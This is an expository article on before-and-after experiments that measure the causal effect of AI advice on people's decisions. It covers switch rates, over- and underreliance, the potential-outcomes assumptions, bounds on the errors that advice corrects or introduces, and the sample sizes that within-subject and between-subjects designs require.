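# Measuring the causal effect of AI advice by recording people's answers with and without it

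## What a before-and-after study of AI advice is

A before-and-after study of AI advice is an experiment in which a person answers a question, sees an AI system's answer, and then answers the question again. Researchers run such studies to find out how the advice affects people's decisions. The AI may be a large language model, a small statistical model that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, or software that marks suspicious spots on a medical image.

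A participant reads a short profile of a person from a US census sample, with age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and a few other facts, and has to say whether this person earned more than $50,000 a year. Her initial answer is no. The screen then shows the AI's prediction, which is yes, with a sentence or two of reasoning. She thinks again, and her final answer is yes. The profile and its question are the case, the single item she has to judge. In another study, the case might be an X-ray or the transcript of a statement that may be a lie.

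A researcher needs the initial answer to distinguish this participant from one who had thought yes all along. Her initial answer differed from the AI's, so this was a disagreement case, and she then adopted the AI's answer, so she made a switch. If she had said yes at the start, she would already have agreed with the AI, and the researcher would have learned nothing about her willingness to follow advice she disagrees with. The census record supplies a fourth piece of information, the correct answer, which shows whether switching helped her.

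She might also have changed her mind on a second look without AI, so treating the change as an effect of the advice takes some assumptions.

### From human advisors to AI

Before researchers used this procedure with AI, Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced it to study advice between people, in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. They called it the judge-advisor system. The judge makes the decision and is responsible for it, while the advisor offers an opinion but has no vote. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, explains that the two psychologists saw a gap in existing research. Group research mostly covered equals working towards a joint verdict, and research on individual decisions left other people out. Neither covered cases such as a patient asking for a second opinion. Sniezek and Buckley fixed the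 two roles and limited contact between judge and advisor to the advice itself, so that researchers could study its effect apart from the rest of the social situation.

In the usual form, the judge first states an opinion without any influence, then receives the advice, then gives a final judgment. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies published between 2006 and 2020 and describes these steps as the typical experimental procedure. According to the review, participants are mostly students or laypeople, decide within minutes, and have no say in whether they get advice. The last point matters when interpreting an AI study because people outside the laboratory often choose whether to ask.

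Researchers could replace the human advisor with a machine with little adjustment, because often no advisor was present anyway. Treffenstädt notes that in many of the older experiments the "advisor" was a series of computer-generated numbers or a record of what earlier participants had said. Sniezek and two colleagues objected in 2004 that an absent advisor cannot react to the judge. This objection is much weaker for an AI that displays one prediction and stops, but it still applies to a chatbot that argues back, because the plain three-step procedure does not capture that exchange.

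*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) is a good example of current practice. Tsuchiya and Baba recruited 348 people on a Japanese crowdsourcing platform and gave each of them 50 cases of one kind: incomes like the one above, reoffending by US defendants, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. Participants made a prediction and rated their confidence, read advice from one or more AIs, and then predicted again. Each AI was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, so its advice was useful but often wrong.

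Those answers were choices between two options. Chang (2014), in *Is It Best to Have It All*, distinguishes such choice tasks from judgment tasks, in which people estimate a quantity, such as a product's sales or the probability of an event. The experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) uses a judgment task. Participants make a numerical forecast, and in the first eight main rounds they then automatically see recommendations from a company's AI, a personal AI, both, or a human expert. In a later block, participants decide whether to make the effort to get the personal AI's advice, a departure from the older practice of giving advice to everyone.

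### Designs and vocabulary

Comparing a participant's initial and final answers is a within-subject comparison because both answers come from the same person. A between-subjects comparison uses answers from different people.

In a before-and-after study, which is a within-subject design, each participant gives an initial answer, sees the advice and gives a final answer on the same case. A between-subjects design uses separate groups. For example, 100 doctors might read a set of X-rays with the AI's marks on the screen while another 100 read the same X-rays without them. The researcher can compare the groups' accuracy, but because each doctor reads each X-ray only once, cannot see which doctors changed their answers after seeing the marks.

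A crossover design is also within-subject, but it separates working with the AI and working without it in time. Half of a team of radiologists might read a set of scans alone in March and with the AI in May, while the other half start with the AI. The weeks in between, called the washout, are meant to let their memory of the scans fade.

In separate-groups and crossover studies, people often get concurrent advice, which appears together with the case, before they have given any answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which some participants saw a risk tool's prediction about an offender straight away. Others first predicted for themselves whether the police would rearrest the offender, then saw the tool's prediction and could revise their own. The timing can matter. In the five studies of *Pushing away from representative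 advice* (2015), people who saw advice first gave fewer estimates close to it than people who formed their own judgment before seeing it.

An elicitation effect is any change in how people respond to advice that comes from having been asked for an initial answer. For example, a person who has just typed "no" may feel bound to defend it. People may also revise their answers on their own. To estimate how often this happens, researchers can add a second-answer control group, whose members answer twice and get no advice in between. If 4 in 100 of them switch from no to yes, then about 4 in 100 advised participants probably made the same switch for reasons unrelated to the AI.

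One experiment can combine designs, so the label "within-subject" may describe only part of it. Tsuchiya and Baba took an initial and a final answer from everyone, but in their main study they assigned different people to one, three or five AIs. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, did something similar with 455 people who made eight personal-finance decisions each, choosing among four or five options. For one group the AI gave advice every time. For the other it withheld advice on two of the middle decisions, and the instructions presented this as a deliberate policy. Everybody chose, read the AI's message, and then saw the question again with their first choice already filled in, to confirm or change. (The pre-filled choice makes keeping one's answer the easier path, a detail worth checking in any study of this type.)

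### Change, movement towards the AI, and accuracy

A study of this kind can ask whether the decision changed, whether it moved towards the AI, and whether it became more accurate. The answers can come apart even on a single case. Suppose a participant has to pick the best of four credit cards, A to D:

| Initial answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Correct answer | Changed? | Moved to the AI's answer? | Accuracy |
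|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | B | Yes | Yes | Improved |
| A | B | B | A | Yes | Yes | Fell |
| A | B | C | C | Yes | No | Improved |
| A | B | A | B | No | No | Still wrong |
| B | B | B | B | No | No | Still right |

In the third row, the advice may have led the participant to reconsider and choose a different answer. In the last row, the participant kept their original answer, which already matched the AI's. A researcher who counts every matching final answer as reliance on the AI will mistakenly include this case.

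When the answers are choices, studies usually measure movement by the switch rate, which is the share of disagreements with the advice that end in a switch. If people switch in 8 of 20 such cases, the rate is 40%. Numerical answers can also move partway. Someone who first estimates 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 120 has moved half the distance to the advice, and that share is called the weight of advice.

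Tsuchiya and Baba report a result that shows why studies should measure how often people switch to the AI's answer separately from how often their final answers match it. In the reoffending task, 80% of final answers matched the AI when there was one AI, and 85% matched the majority when there were five, a statistically significant rise. Their measure of switching rose from 0.33 to 0.40, which was not significant, and they concluded that people did not rely more on the AIs when there were five. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest increase in switching, but the rise in matching does not establish that there was one.

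In the same data, participants sometimes changed their answers without becoming more accurate. When three AIs agreed unanimously about an income, participants who had initially disagreed with them mostly switched, at an average rate of 0.84. Accuracy on those cases did not improve, probably because the initial answers were already good. When five AIs split three to two, final answers were not significantly more accurate than initial ones in any of the three tasks, but accuracy improved in all three when the split was four to one.

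Wolczynski and colleagues designed their questions to separate following the AI's advice from making a better decision. Every question had two equally good options, and in the last two decisions a participant who had picked one of them got a recommendation for the other. Accepting it changed the participant's answer and moved it towards the AI's, but left the decision as good as before.

Researchers need to know the correct answer to tell whether a switch was a success or a mistake. Overreliance is following wrong advice, as in the second row of the table, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice, as in the fourth. A high switch rate can reflect either good judgment or blind obedience, depending on how often the AI was right when people switched.

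### Who uses the answers

Designers of decision aids often start by checking whether people change their answers, since advice that nobody takes cannot help. Wolczynski and colleagues tested whether people accept an AI's advice more often if it sometimes stays silent. Among people who rated their own financial skill highly, acceptance in the last two decisions was 38% with the AI that always advised and 53% with the one that sometimes held back. Among everyone else, it was 73% and 68%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A designer could reasonably conclude that holding back advice suits some users better than others. Because all the advice was sound, the experiment doesn't show what happens when a more receptive user gets bad advice.

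Medical regulators care mostly about accuracy. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends ways to test software that helps radiologists detect disease. According to a summary by the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), a sound study of such software includes both unaided and aided readings of the images. The trade outlet AuntMinnie reports in *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* that makers must present test results showing that the device improves readers' performance. Either a before-and-after design or a crossover design with a washout can supply both readings. Counting how often readers changed their diagnoses would not meet the requirement, because a device could change many diagnoses without improving any.

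Other researchers ask whether people can correct a faulty AI. This matters because the European AI Act calls for human oversight of high-stakes systems, which does little good if the overseer cannot spot errors. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. People and AI disagreed on about a third of the cases. When the AI was right, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time, and when it was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. On those averages, people held on to a wrong answer against good advice in about 14 of every 100 cases and gave up a right one for bad advice in fewer than 3, so underreliance was by far the more common mistake. The pooled rates should be read with some caution because only five of the underlying studies had the same people judge the same cases with and without advice.

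The 80% figure does not hold in every setting either. When a single AI gave wrong advice, Tsuchiya and Baba's participants kept a correct answer 73% of the time when predicting reoffending and 49% of the time when predicting income. When three AIs gave the same wrong advice about income, participants kept a correct answer 21% of the time.

Oversight also requires more than holding on to a correct answer. In Berger and colleagues' data, the AI was wrong in 23% of all cases, but people's own answers disagreed with the wrong advice in only 13% of all cases. In the other 10% or so, the person had made the same mistake, so there was no disagreement to prompt a second look. Including those cases, people ended up with the right answer only about half the time when the AI was wrong.

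## The causal effect and the assumptions that identify it

Advice changes a person's answer if she would have answered differently without it. Each participant therefore has two possible final answers on each case, which statisticians call potential outcomes. Y(1) is the final answer she would give with the advice on the screen, and Y(0) is the final answer she would give at the same moment without it. The effect of the advice for that person on that case is the difference between them. If she is estimating a quantity and would say 120 with advice and 100 without, the effect is 20. If she is choosing between options, the researcher can ask whether Y(1) and Y(0) differ, or can score each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong and subtract the score for Y(0) from the score for Y(1), which makes the effect on accuracy +1, 0 or −1.

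The participant who changed her mind about the census profile finished on yes, so her Y(1) is yes. Her Y(0) is missing. Once she has seen the prediction, nobody can find out what she would have answered at that moment without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this obstacle the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference: a researcher can observe how a unit responds to a treatment or how it responds to the alternative, but never both. (In an advice study, the unit is one person judging one case.)

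Holland describes two ways around the problem. The "statistical solution" is to estimate an average effect instead of individual ones. A researcher assigns the treatment at random, which makes the treated and untreated units alike on average, and compares the two groups. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, did this with real bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated a risk score for every arrested person but gave it to the judge only when the case number ended in an even digit. Over 1,891 cases, the score made little difference to the judge's decisions on average. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, later found that the judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations in about 70% of cases when the judge hadn't seen them and in 75.5% when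 the judge had. Nobody knows which decisions the tool changed, because each defendant had only one hearing, either with the score or without it.

The "scientific solution" looks at the effect on an individual unit and assumes that some things about that unit stay constant. In Holland's example, a person flicks a light switch and the room lights up. People accept that the switch caused this because they assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. They would be less sure if the light had been going on and off by itself all evening. A before-and-after study relies on the same reasoning when the researcher uses a person's initial answer in place of the missing Y(0).

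### Three assumptions

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, asked people to guess which of three game-show contestants was telling the truth, showed them an AI's guess, and let them switch to it. They write that seeing each person's guesses with and without the advice gives causal insight into decisions and switching. That is correct if three things are true:

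1. Stable answers: without advice, the participant would have kept the initial answer.
2. No elicitation effect: giving an initial answer does not alter the response to the advice.
3. No spillover: advice on earlier cases does not affect answers on later ones.

In 1986, Holland stated assumptions close to the first two. "Temporal stability" means that the untreated response does not depend on when the researcher measures it, and "causal transience" means that measuring it does not affect the treated response measured afterwards.

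Hernán and Robins give a short proof that such conditions are enough in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024). Zeus throws a lightning bolt one morning and his blood pressure goes up. The next morning he doesn't throw one, and it stays normal. Suppose that nothing carries over from one day to the next, that his blood pressure without a bolt would be β on both days, and that a bolt adds α on either day. The readings are then α + β and β, and their difference is α, the effect of the bolt on Zeus. If his normal blood pressure differs by 3 points between the two days, the result is wrong by 3 points, and the error cannot be detected from the two readings. Hernán and Robins call these assumptions very strong.

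A participant cannot unsee an AI's answer, so in a before-and-after study the unaided answer always comes first. This is a disadvantage compared with a crossover design, where some participants receive the treatment first and others receive it second. Any drift that affects everyone equally then cancels out when the researcher combines the two orders. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that a crossover design can also tolerate effects that carry over from one period to the next, provided they are equally large on average in both orders. A before-and-after study has only one order, so it cannot cancel out drift or carryover effects in this way.

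### When the answer would have changed anyway

When the answers are numbers or scores, the change a researcher observes has two parts:

final answer − initial answer = [Y(1) − Y(0)] + [Y(0) − initial answer]

The first bracket is the effect of the advice. The second is how much the participant's answer would have changed without the advice, for instance because she reread the profile or had been guessing. Assuming that answers are stable means assuming that the second bracket is zero.

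Theoretical work sometimes assumes that people's initial answers would stay the same without advice. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) models an AI that decides when to advise an expert, and the expert's initial decision becomes final whenever the AI gives no advice. Whether real people behave this way probably depends on the task. N-of-1 trials in medicine, in which a single patient alternates between treatments, have a similar problem. According to *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials* (2024), a simple difference in means gives an unbiased estimate when the patient's condition is stable, as with chronic pain, and each treatment wears off before the next. An opinion may be about as stable as that when a radiologist has studied an image for several minutes, but perhaps not when a crowdworker has spent six seconds estimating a stranger's income.

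Unstable answers are especially misleading when there are only two options. If the participant said no and the AI says yes, any change of mind, whatever its cause, will match the AI's answer and look like an effect of the advice. With five options, a spontaneous change would often be to an answer the AI didn't give.

If this assumption fails, the study still correctly measures how much people's answers changed, but researchers cannot attribute the whole change to the advice. They can estimate how much answers would have changed anyway by adding a control group that answers twice without advice. If advised participants gain 5 points of accuracy between their two answers and the controls gain 2, the advice accounts for 3 points, provided the researchers assigned people to the groups at random.

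### When answering first changes the response

In a before-and-after study, Y(1) and Y(0) are both outcomes for someone who has already given an answer. These potential outcomes may differ from those of someone who sees the advice together with the case. Survey researchers face the same problem when they ask questions before a treatment. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (2023) uses separate symbols for a respondent's outcome depending on whether certain questions come before or after the treatment. In one of its examples, an experiment frames an issue around grievances over land. Asking people beforehand how secure they feel about their own land could change how they react to the framing.

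If this is the only assumption that fails, the result is still an effect of advice, but for people who have already committed to an answer. Suppose such people follow the AI in 30% of disagreements, while people who see its answer straight away would follow it in 45% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. A before-and-after study that finds 30% has made no mistake. For a hospital where radiologists must record their own reading before the software shows its marks, 30% is the figure to use. For a hospital where the marks are there from the beginning, it would be too low. (The numbers are invented, and the difference could also go the other way.)

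A more serious problem arises when a study asks only some of its groups for an initial answer. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some stated a preliminary preference and then discussed the decision with ChatGPT or another person before making it. The control group did neither. Any comparison with the controls therefore combines the effect of the conversation with the effect of having stated a preference. The paper reports that neither kind of advice changed what people did with the money. This may be because the advice was too weak to matter, or because people held on to a preference they had just typed in. Asking the controls for a preliminary preference too would have removed this ambiguity. The comparison between ChatGPT and the human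 adviser avoids the problem because both groups stated a preference first.

### When earlier advice affects later cases

Most studies give each participant many cases, and advice on one case can affect answers to later ones. Participants may come to trust the AI, or catch it in an error and stop listening. Statisticians usually rule out such effects by making the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), part of which is that treating one unit does not affect another. Imai and colleagues made this assumption for the Dane County trial, used only each person's first arrest in the study period, and reported evidence for the assumption.

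Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt this because one judge handled all the cases. In their models, the judge's willingness to follow the tool depends on what the judge has already seen of it. That willingness rises as the score appears in more cases and falls as high-risk warnings or visible errors accumulate.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects an estimate. Suppose a judge follows the tool in a share of disagreements equal to 20% plus 0.4 times the share of past cases in which she saw its score. Suppose also that the tool recommends the harsher decision 30 percentage points more often than she would choose it alone. If the trial shows her the score in half the cases, she follows the tool in 40% of disagreements, and the estimated effect is 0.4 × 30 = 12 points. If she saw the score in every case,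 she would follow the tool in 60% of disagreements, and the effect would be 18 points. The trial therefore underestimates the effect a county would see if it adopted the tool for every case.

Raji and Liu also explain why a standard test for spillover could miss this. The test reshuffles which cases came with a score but keeps the share of cases with scores the same. In these models the spillover depends on that share, so reshuffling makes almost no difference. When they simulated other ways of assigning the Dane County cases, the estimated effect changed by up to a factor of ten for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. Those figures follow from the behaviour they assumed, so they show how bad the problem could be without measuring how bad it actually was.

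A before-and-after study usually shows advice on every case, which avoids the problem of judges who see it on only some. But if participants learn something useful from the advice on cases 1 to 29, the AI has already influenced their initial answer on case 30, and the change on that case understates the AI's contribution. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) describes a design that can check for this. Participants worked through four events, with 146 getting advice on the middle two and 154 getting none. Everyone did the last event unaided, so a difference between the groups there would be an effect of the earlier advice.

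If spillover occurs, the study still estimates an effect, but that effect is specific to how much advice participants received, how much of it was wrong and the order it came in. Only the first case is unaffected, because no advice came before it. Spillover affects comparisons between kinds of advice more than the overall estimate. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, everyone gets advice from the company's AI in rounds 1 and 2, the personal AI in rounds 3 and 4 and the human expert in rounds 5 and 6. If people move less towards the expert's advice, the reason could be the expert or the four earlier rounds.

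Statistical adjustment does not reliably solve this problem. Bojinov, Rambachan and Shephard (2021) show that estimates from linear fixed-effects regression, a common method for repeated measurements, cannot be interpreted causally if earlier treatments affect later outcomes and treatment assignments are correlated over time. Varying the order of conditions helps, but identifying the effect still requires a further assumption, according to *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025).

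### What paired answers add

Comparing separate groups, one with AI advice and one without, does not require assuming that answers are stable or that there is no elicitation effect. Researchers still record both answers from the same person because they would learn much less about individuals from separate groups.

Suppose 60% of answers are right in a group without advice and 65% in a group with it, and both groups are large enough that we can ignore chance. The advice has produced a net gain of 5 points. It may have corrected 5 errors in every 100 answers and introduced none, or corrected many and introduced nearly as many, and the difference would matter to a hospital.

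Per 100 answers, let c be the number that advice corrects (wrong without it, right with it) and n the number of errors it introduces (right without it, wrong with it). The 60 right answers without advice are those that are right either way plus n. The 65 right answers with advice are those that are right either way plus c. Subtracting the first total from the second gives c − n = 5.

The two accuracy rates also limit n. Every answer that advice spoils is one of the 60 that would have been right without it and one of the 35 that are wrong with it, so n is at most 35. This means n lies between 0 and 35, and c, which is always 5 larger, lies between 5 and 40. The table shows both extremes and one possible result of a before-and-after study with the same accuracy rates.

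| Per 100 answers | Fewest errors introduced | Most errors introduced | Paired answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without advice, right with it | 60 | 25 | 53 |
| Wrong without, right with (corrected) | 5 | 40 | 12 |
| Right without, wrong with (introduced) | 0 | 35 | 7 |
| Wrong without, wrong with | 35 | 0 | 28 |
| Accuracy without and with advice | 60 and 65 | 60 and 65 | 60 and 65 |

More participants would not help the separate-groups researcher choose between the columns, since they all fit the two accuracy rates perfectly. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that bounds of this kind are the tightest possible. If p0 is accuracy without the treatment and p1 is accuracy with it, the share harmed is at least p0 − p1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p0 and 1 − p1. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) gives the best possible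 bounds for numerical outcomes and corrects a formula Fan and Park published in 2010. *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) covers outcomes that take a limited set of values.

The same arithmetic applies to the Dane County judge, whose agreement with the tool rose from 69.9% to 75.5%, a net increase of 5.6 points. That increase is equally compatible with the tool moving 5.6 decisions in every 100 into agreement and none out of it, or moving about 30 in and about 24.5 out. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating only quantities that do not depend on the joint pattern of decisions with and without the tool, such as the difference in error rates, which was close to zero.

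Kallus also shows how to narrow the bounds by calculating them separately for different kinds of cases and then adding them up. In an advice study, an obvious way to divide the cases is by whether the AI was right. Suppose it was right on 70 of every 100 cases. On those 70, the group without advice gets 45 right and the group with advice gets 57. On the other 30, the group without advice gets 15 right and the group with advice gets 8. Overall accuracy is still 60% and 65%, but the researcher knows that advice introduced at least 7 errors, because correct answers fell from 15 to 8 where the AI was wrong. The upper bound falls to 28, because advice could have introduced at most 13 errors where the AI was right and at most 15 where it was wrong.

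Separate groups can give an exact answer with one more assumption. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) assumes monotonicity, which means roughly that recommending an option never drives anyone away from it. If there are only two options, right advice can then only correct errors and wrong advice can only introduce them. In the example, advice must have corrected 12 errors and introduced 7. But monotonicity does not always hold. Some participants in *Pushing away from representative advice* seem to have moved away from the advice they saw.

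A before-and-after study records each participant's two answers in one row of the table, so the 12 and the 7 can be counted directly, without bounds. These counts describe how answers changed, whatever the cause. Crediting the *advice* with correcting 12 errors also requires assuming that answers were stable, meaning that they would not have changed without the advice.

Suppose instead that some people would have changed their answers without advice. A second-answer control group has the same 60 right and 40 wrong initial answers per 100, then corrects 3 errors and introduces 3. Its accuracy stays at 60%, so the net effect of the advice is still 5 points. Among people who began with a wrong answer, 12 end up right with advice and 3 would have without it. The advice therefore corrected between 9 and 12 of these answers, depending on how many of the 3 who would have recovered alone are among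 the 12. It may also have kept up to 3 people from recovering. With the same reasoning applied to those who began with a right answer, the advice corrected between 9 and 15 errors in total and introduced between 4 and 10. These ranges are less precise than the exact counts of 12 and 7, but much narrower than the ranges of 5 to 40 and 0 to 35 we would have without initial answers. Recording the initial answer is therefore useful even when it is a poor substitute for Y(0), because it divides people into groups who would probably have answered alike.

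### Receiving advice, and what kind of advice

All of this concerns the effect of receiving advice compared with receiving none. Holland stresses that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, and a before-and-after study with one AI makes only one comparison. Its participants get a particular answer, perhaps with reasons, from a source that is labelled as AI and is right a certain share of the time. The change in their answers is the effect of all these features together. To find out what any one feature contributes, a researcher has to vary it and hold the rest constant.

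To measure the effect of the advice's content, researchers need to show participants different advice on the same case under the same label. For example, half the participants might see the AI predict a high income for a given person, and the other half a low one.

The effect of the AI's accuracy is harder to identify. Comparing how often people switch when the AI is right with how often they switch when it is wrong does not isolate this effect, because the cases differ, and those the AI gets wrong may also be harder for people. Bhattacharya and colleagues built three advisors that were right on 20%, 40% and 60% of transcripts, each with its own five transcripts. Participants did worse than chance on the worst advisor's transcripts before seeing any advice, so comparing the advisors mixes the quality of the advice with the difficulty of the transcripts. The researchers also made a comparison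 that avoids this problem. For each advisor, they told only some participants how accurate it was, and kept the transcripts and advice the same. This measures the effect of knowing the accuracy rate, not the effect of the accuracy itself.

Wolczynski and colleagues instead held the accuracy of the advice constant. Self-confident users accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes gave none, and better advice cannot explain that difference. Withholding advice could still have affected these users in more than one way, because they had also received two fewer recommendations by the time they reached the last decisions.

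To isolate the label's effect, a researcher shows the same text under different labels. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) describes a design in which participants read financial advice in the style of an AI, an expert or an online community, with a label that was correct, missing or deliberately wrong. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports that, in a comparison of this kind, the same AI advice was rated 0.47 standard deviations higher for overall quality when labelled "Expert" than when unlabelled, a moderate difference. Relabelling changed the ratings of expert advice much less. However, people who rate advice more highly will not necessarily follow it more often.

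Wrong labels also require deceiving participants, which some researchers refuse to do. Participants in the donation experiment were promised that there would be no deception, so those who thought they were chatting with an AI really were. As a result, the AI and human conversations differed in both what the adviser said and who was saying it, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

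## Testing the same participants or separate groups

Comparing separate groups avoids two of the assumptions behind a before-and-after study, but it takes more participants, and can take six or seven times as many to detect a small effect. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have argued about this choice since at least the 1970s, and most of their arguments apply to studies of AI advice.

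### Why comparing people with themselves is more precise

Suppose participants estimate house prices. Some people guess high on every house and others guess low. If more of the high guessers happen to land in the group with advice, that group's average will be higher even if the advice does nothing. Random assignment balances the groups on average over many repetitions, but they can still differ in any single study. In a before-and-after study, a high guesser guesses high both times, so subtracting her initial answer from her final one removes the effect of this habit.

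The variance of an estimate measures how much it would vary if the researcher repeated the study with new participants. Let σ be the standard deviation of people's answers, and assume it is the same with and without advice. Let ρ be the correlation between a person's two answers. It is 0 if the initial answer gives no clue to the final one, and close to 1 if people who start higher than others also finish higher by about as much. The variance of the estimated average effect is then:

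- separate groups, with n people in each: 2σ²/n
- the same participants, with n people in all: 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

With separate groups of n people, the average with advice and the average without it each have an error variance of σ²/n, so their difference has a variance of 2σ²/n. When the same people supply both averages, an error that raises one tends to raise the other, so part of it cancels when the researcher subtracts. Testing the same people also requires only n participants instead of 2n.

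To turn this into a sample size, the researcher chooses the smallest effect worth detecting and two error rates. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of declaring an effect when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size if it exists (the power). The chosen effect then has to be 2.8 times the standard error, which is the square root of the variance. If that effect is d standard deviations, each separate group needs about 15.7/d² people. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations therefore requires 393 people per group, or 786 in total. A study with paired answers needs 393 × (1 − ρ) people in total, which is 118 when the correlation ρ is 0.7.

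| Correlation between the two answers | Same participants, total | Separate groups, total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 786 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 118 | 786 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 197 | 786 | 4.0 |
| 0.3 | 275 | 786 | 2.9 |
| 0 | 393 | 786 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of zero, testing the same participants requires fewer people only because each person gives two answers instead of one, so a researcher who pays by the answer saves no money. Halving the effect to 0.1 standard deviations would multiply every sample size in the table by four.

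The correlation between initial and final answers depends on the task. It will be high if people differ in lasting ways, such as in skill or optimism, and low if they are mostly guessing. The advice can also lower it. If everybody adopted the AI's number, final answers would be unrelated to initial ones. A researcher planning a study should therefore estimate the correlation from a small pilot that includes the advice, not from people who answered the same question twice without it.

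The same formula is simpler when answers are either right or wrong. In the earlier example, accuracy rose from 60% to 65% because advice corrected 12 answers in every 100 and introduced 7 errors. The correlation between the two scores is about 0.6. Unchanged answers add nothing to the change in accuracy, so its variance depends mainly on the 19 answers that changed. If each person judges one case, a before-and-after study needs 589 people to detect this 5-point gain, while a study with separate groups needs 1,468 per group, or 2,936 in all. Giving everyone more cases reduces the number of people needed in both designs. However, 20 cases from each of 30 people usually provide less information than one case from each of 600, because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

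*The Experimentalist Looks Within* (List, 2025), an economist's guide to these designs, reports simulations consistent with this. Their settings imply a correlation of about 0.7 and, in the hardest case, an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. Separate groups then needed up to four times as many subjects. This is below the 6.7 in the table, partly because List's separate groups also answered twice, each time under the same condition. He also cites earlier simulations in which the factor was between four and eight, which is what the formula gives for correlations between 0.5 and 0.75.

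These figures are for a before-and-after study in which everyone gets advice. Adding a second-answer control group means comparing different people again, which requires more participants. If the researcher compares the groups' final answers and uses regression to adjust for the initial ones, the variance of the estimated effect is 2σ²(1 − ρ²)/n, with n people in each group. At a correlation of 0.7, the study needs 201 people per group, or 402 in total. That is more than three times as many as without the control group, but about half as many as separate groups would need without initial answers.

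### The debate over asking people twice

Political scientists have tested whether this precision comes at the price of a distorted result. Many of them avoided asking the same question twice because they expected people to stick to their initial answers for the sake of consistency. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared the designs directly in six studies. Asking twice gave much the same results as asking once, with considerably greater precision. As later researchers summarise their figures, detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% power takes around 1,000 respondents if the survey asks once, and between 200 and 600 if it asks twice, depending on the correlation. (The formula above gives 786 for the first figure, so they were a little more cautious.)

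Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated the test on a much larger scale. They reran six published survey experiments on each of three samples of American adults, 13,163 people in total, and randomly assigned respondents to answer once or twice. This time the effects were slightly but consistently smaller when people answered twice. They still recommend asking twice in most cases, because a precise estimate that is a little too small will usually be closer to the truth than an unbiased one with a large random error.

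The strength of that argument depends on the size of the study. Suppose, for illustration, that asking for an initial answer shrinks a true effect of 0.20 standard deviations to 0.18, and that the correlation is 0.7. With 400 participants, the before-and-after estimate will typically be off by about 0.04, including the bias, and the separate-groups estimate by about 0.10. More participants reduce the random error but not the bias, so beyond roughly 8,500 participants the separate-groups estimate is more accurate. If the effect shrank to 0.15 instead, that threshold would fall to about 1,400. Few studies of AI advice have close to 8,500 participants, but some online experiments could reach 1,400.

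The direction of the bias may vary. *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* describes two survey experiments that tested two opposing predictions. People might stay close to their initial opinion to look consistent, which would make effects smaller, or they might treat the second question as an invitation to update, which would make effects larger. The results supported the second prediction. In a study of AI advice, a screen with the question "would you like to change your answer?" could be such an invitation.

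Liu and Zhang demonstrate the extra precision by reanalysing an experiment by Clifford and colleagues, in which 453 people rated government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", in random order. Using both answers, the estimated difference was −0.278 on a three-point scale, with a standard error of 0.033. Using only each person's first answer, as in a separate-groups study, it was −0.289, with a standard error of 0.070. Halving the standard error normally requires four times as many participants. By the formula, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.57 between each person's two answers.

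When researchers collect both answers from each participant, Liu and Zhang advise against testing whether the first question affected the second and using only the first answers if it did. They deliberately created a distortion by lowering the second answers by 0.20 points for people who had seen the questions in one of the two orders, and the standard test failed to detect it. This test has less power than the test for the main effect, so it tends to miss distortions large enough to matter. They recommend arguing from knowledge of the task that any distortion is small, then reporting how large it would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

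This survey research supports before-and-after studies of AI advice only indirectly. The designs that Clifford and Jordan and their colleagues tested randomize either who gets the treatment or which version comes first. This protects against drift, and a before-and-after study without a control group lacks that protection. The surveys show that asking twice makes estimates more precise and distorts them little, but they do not show that a researcher can safely leave out the controls.

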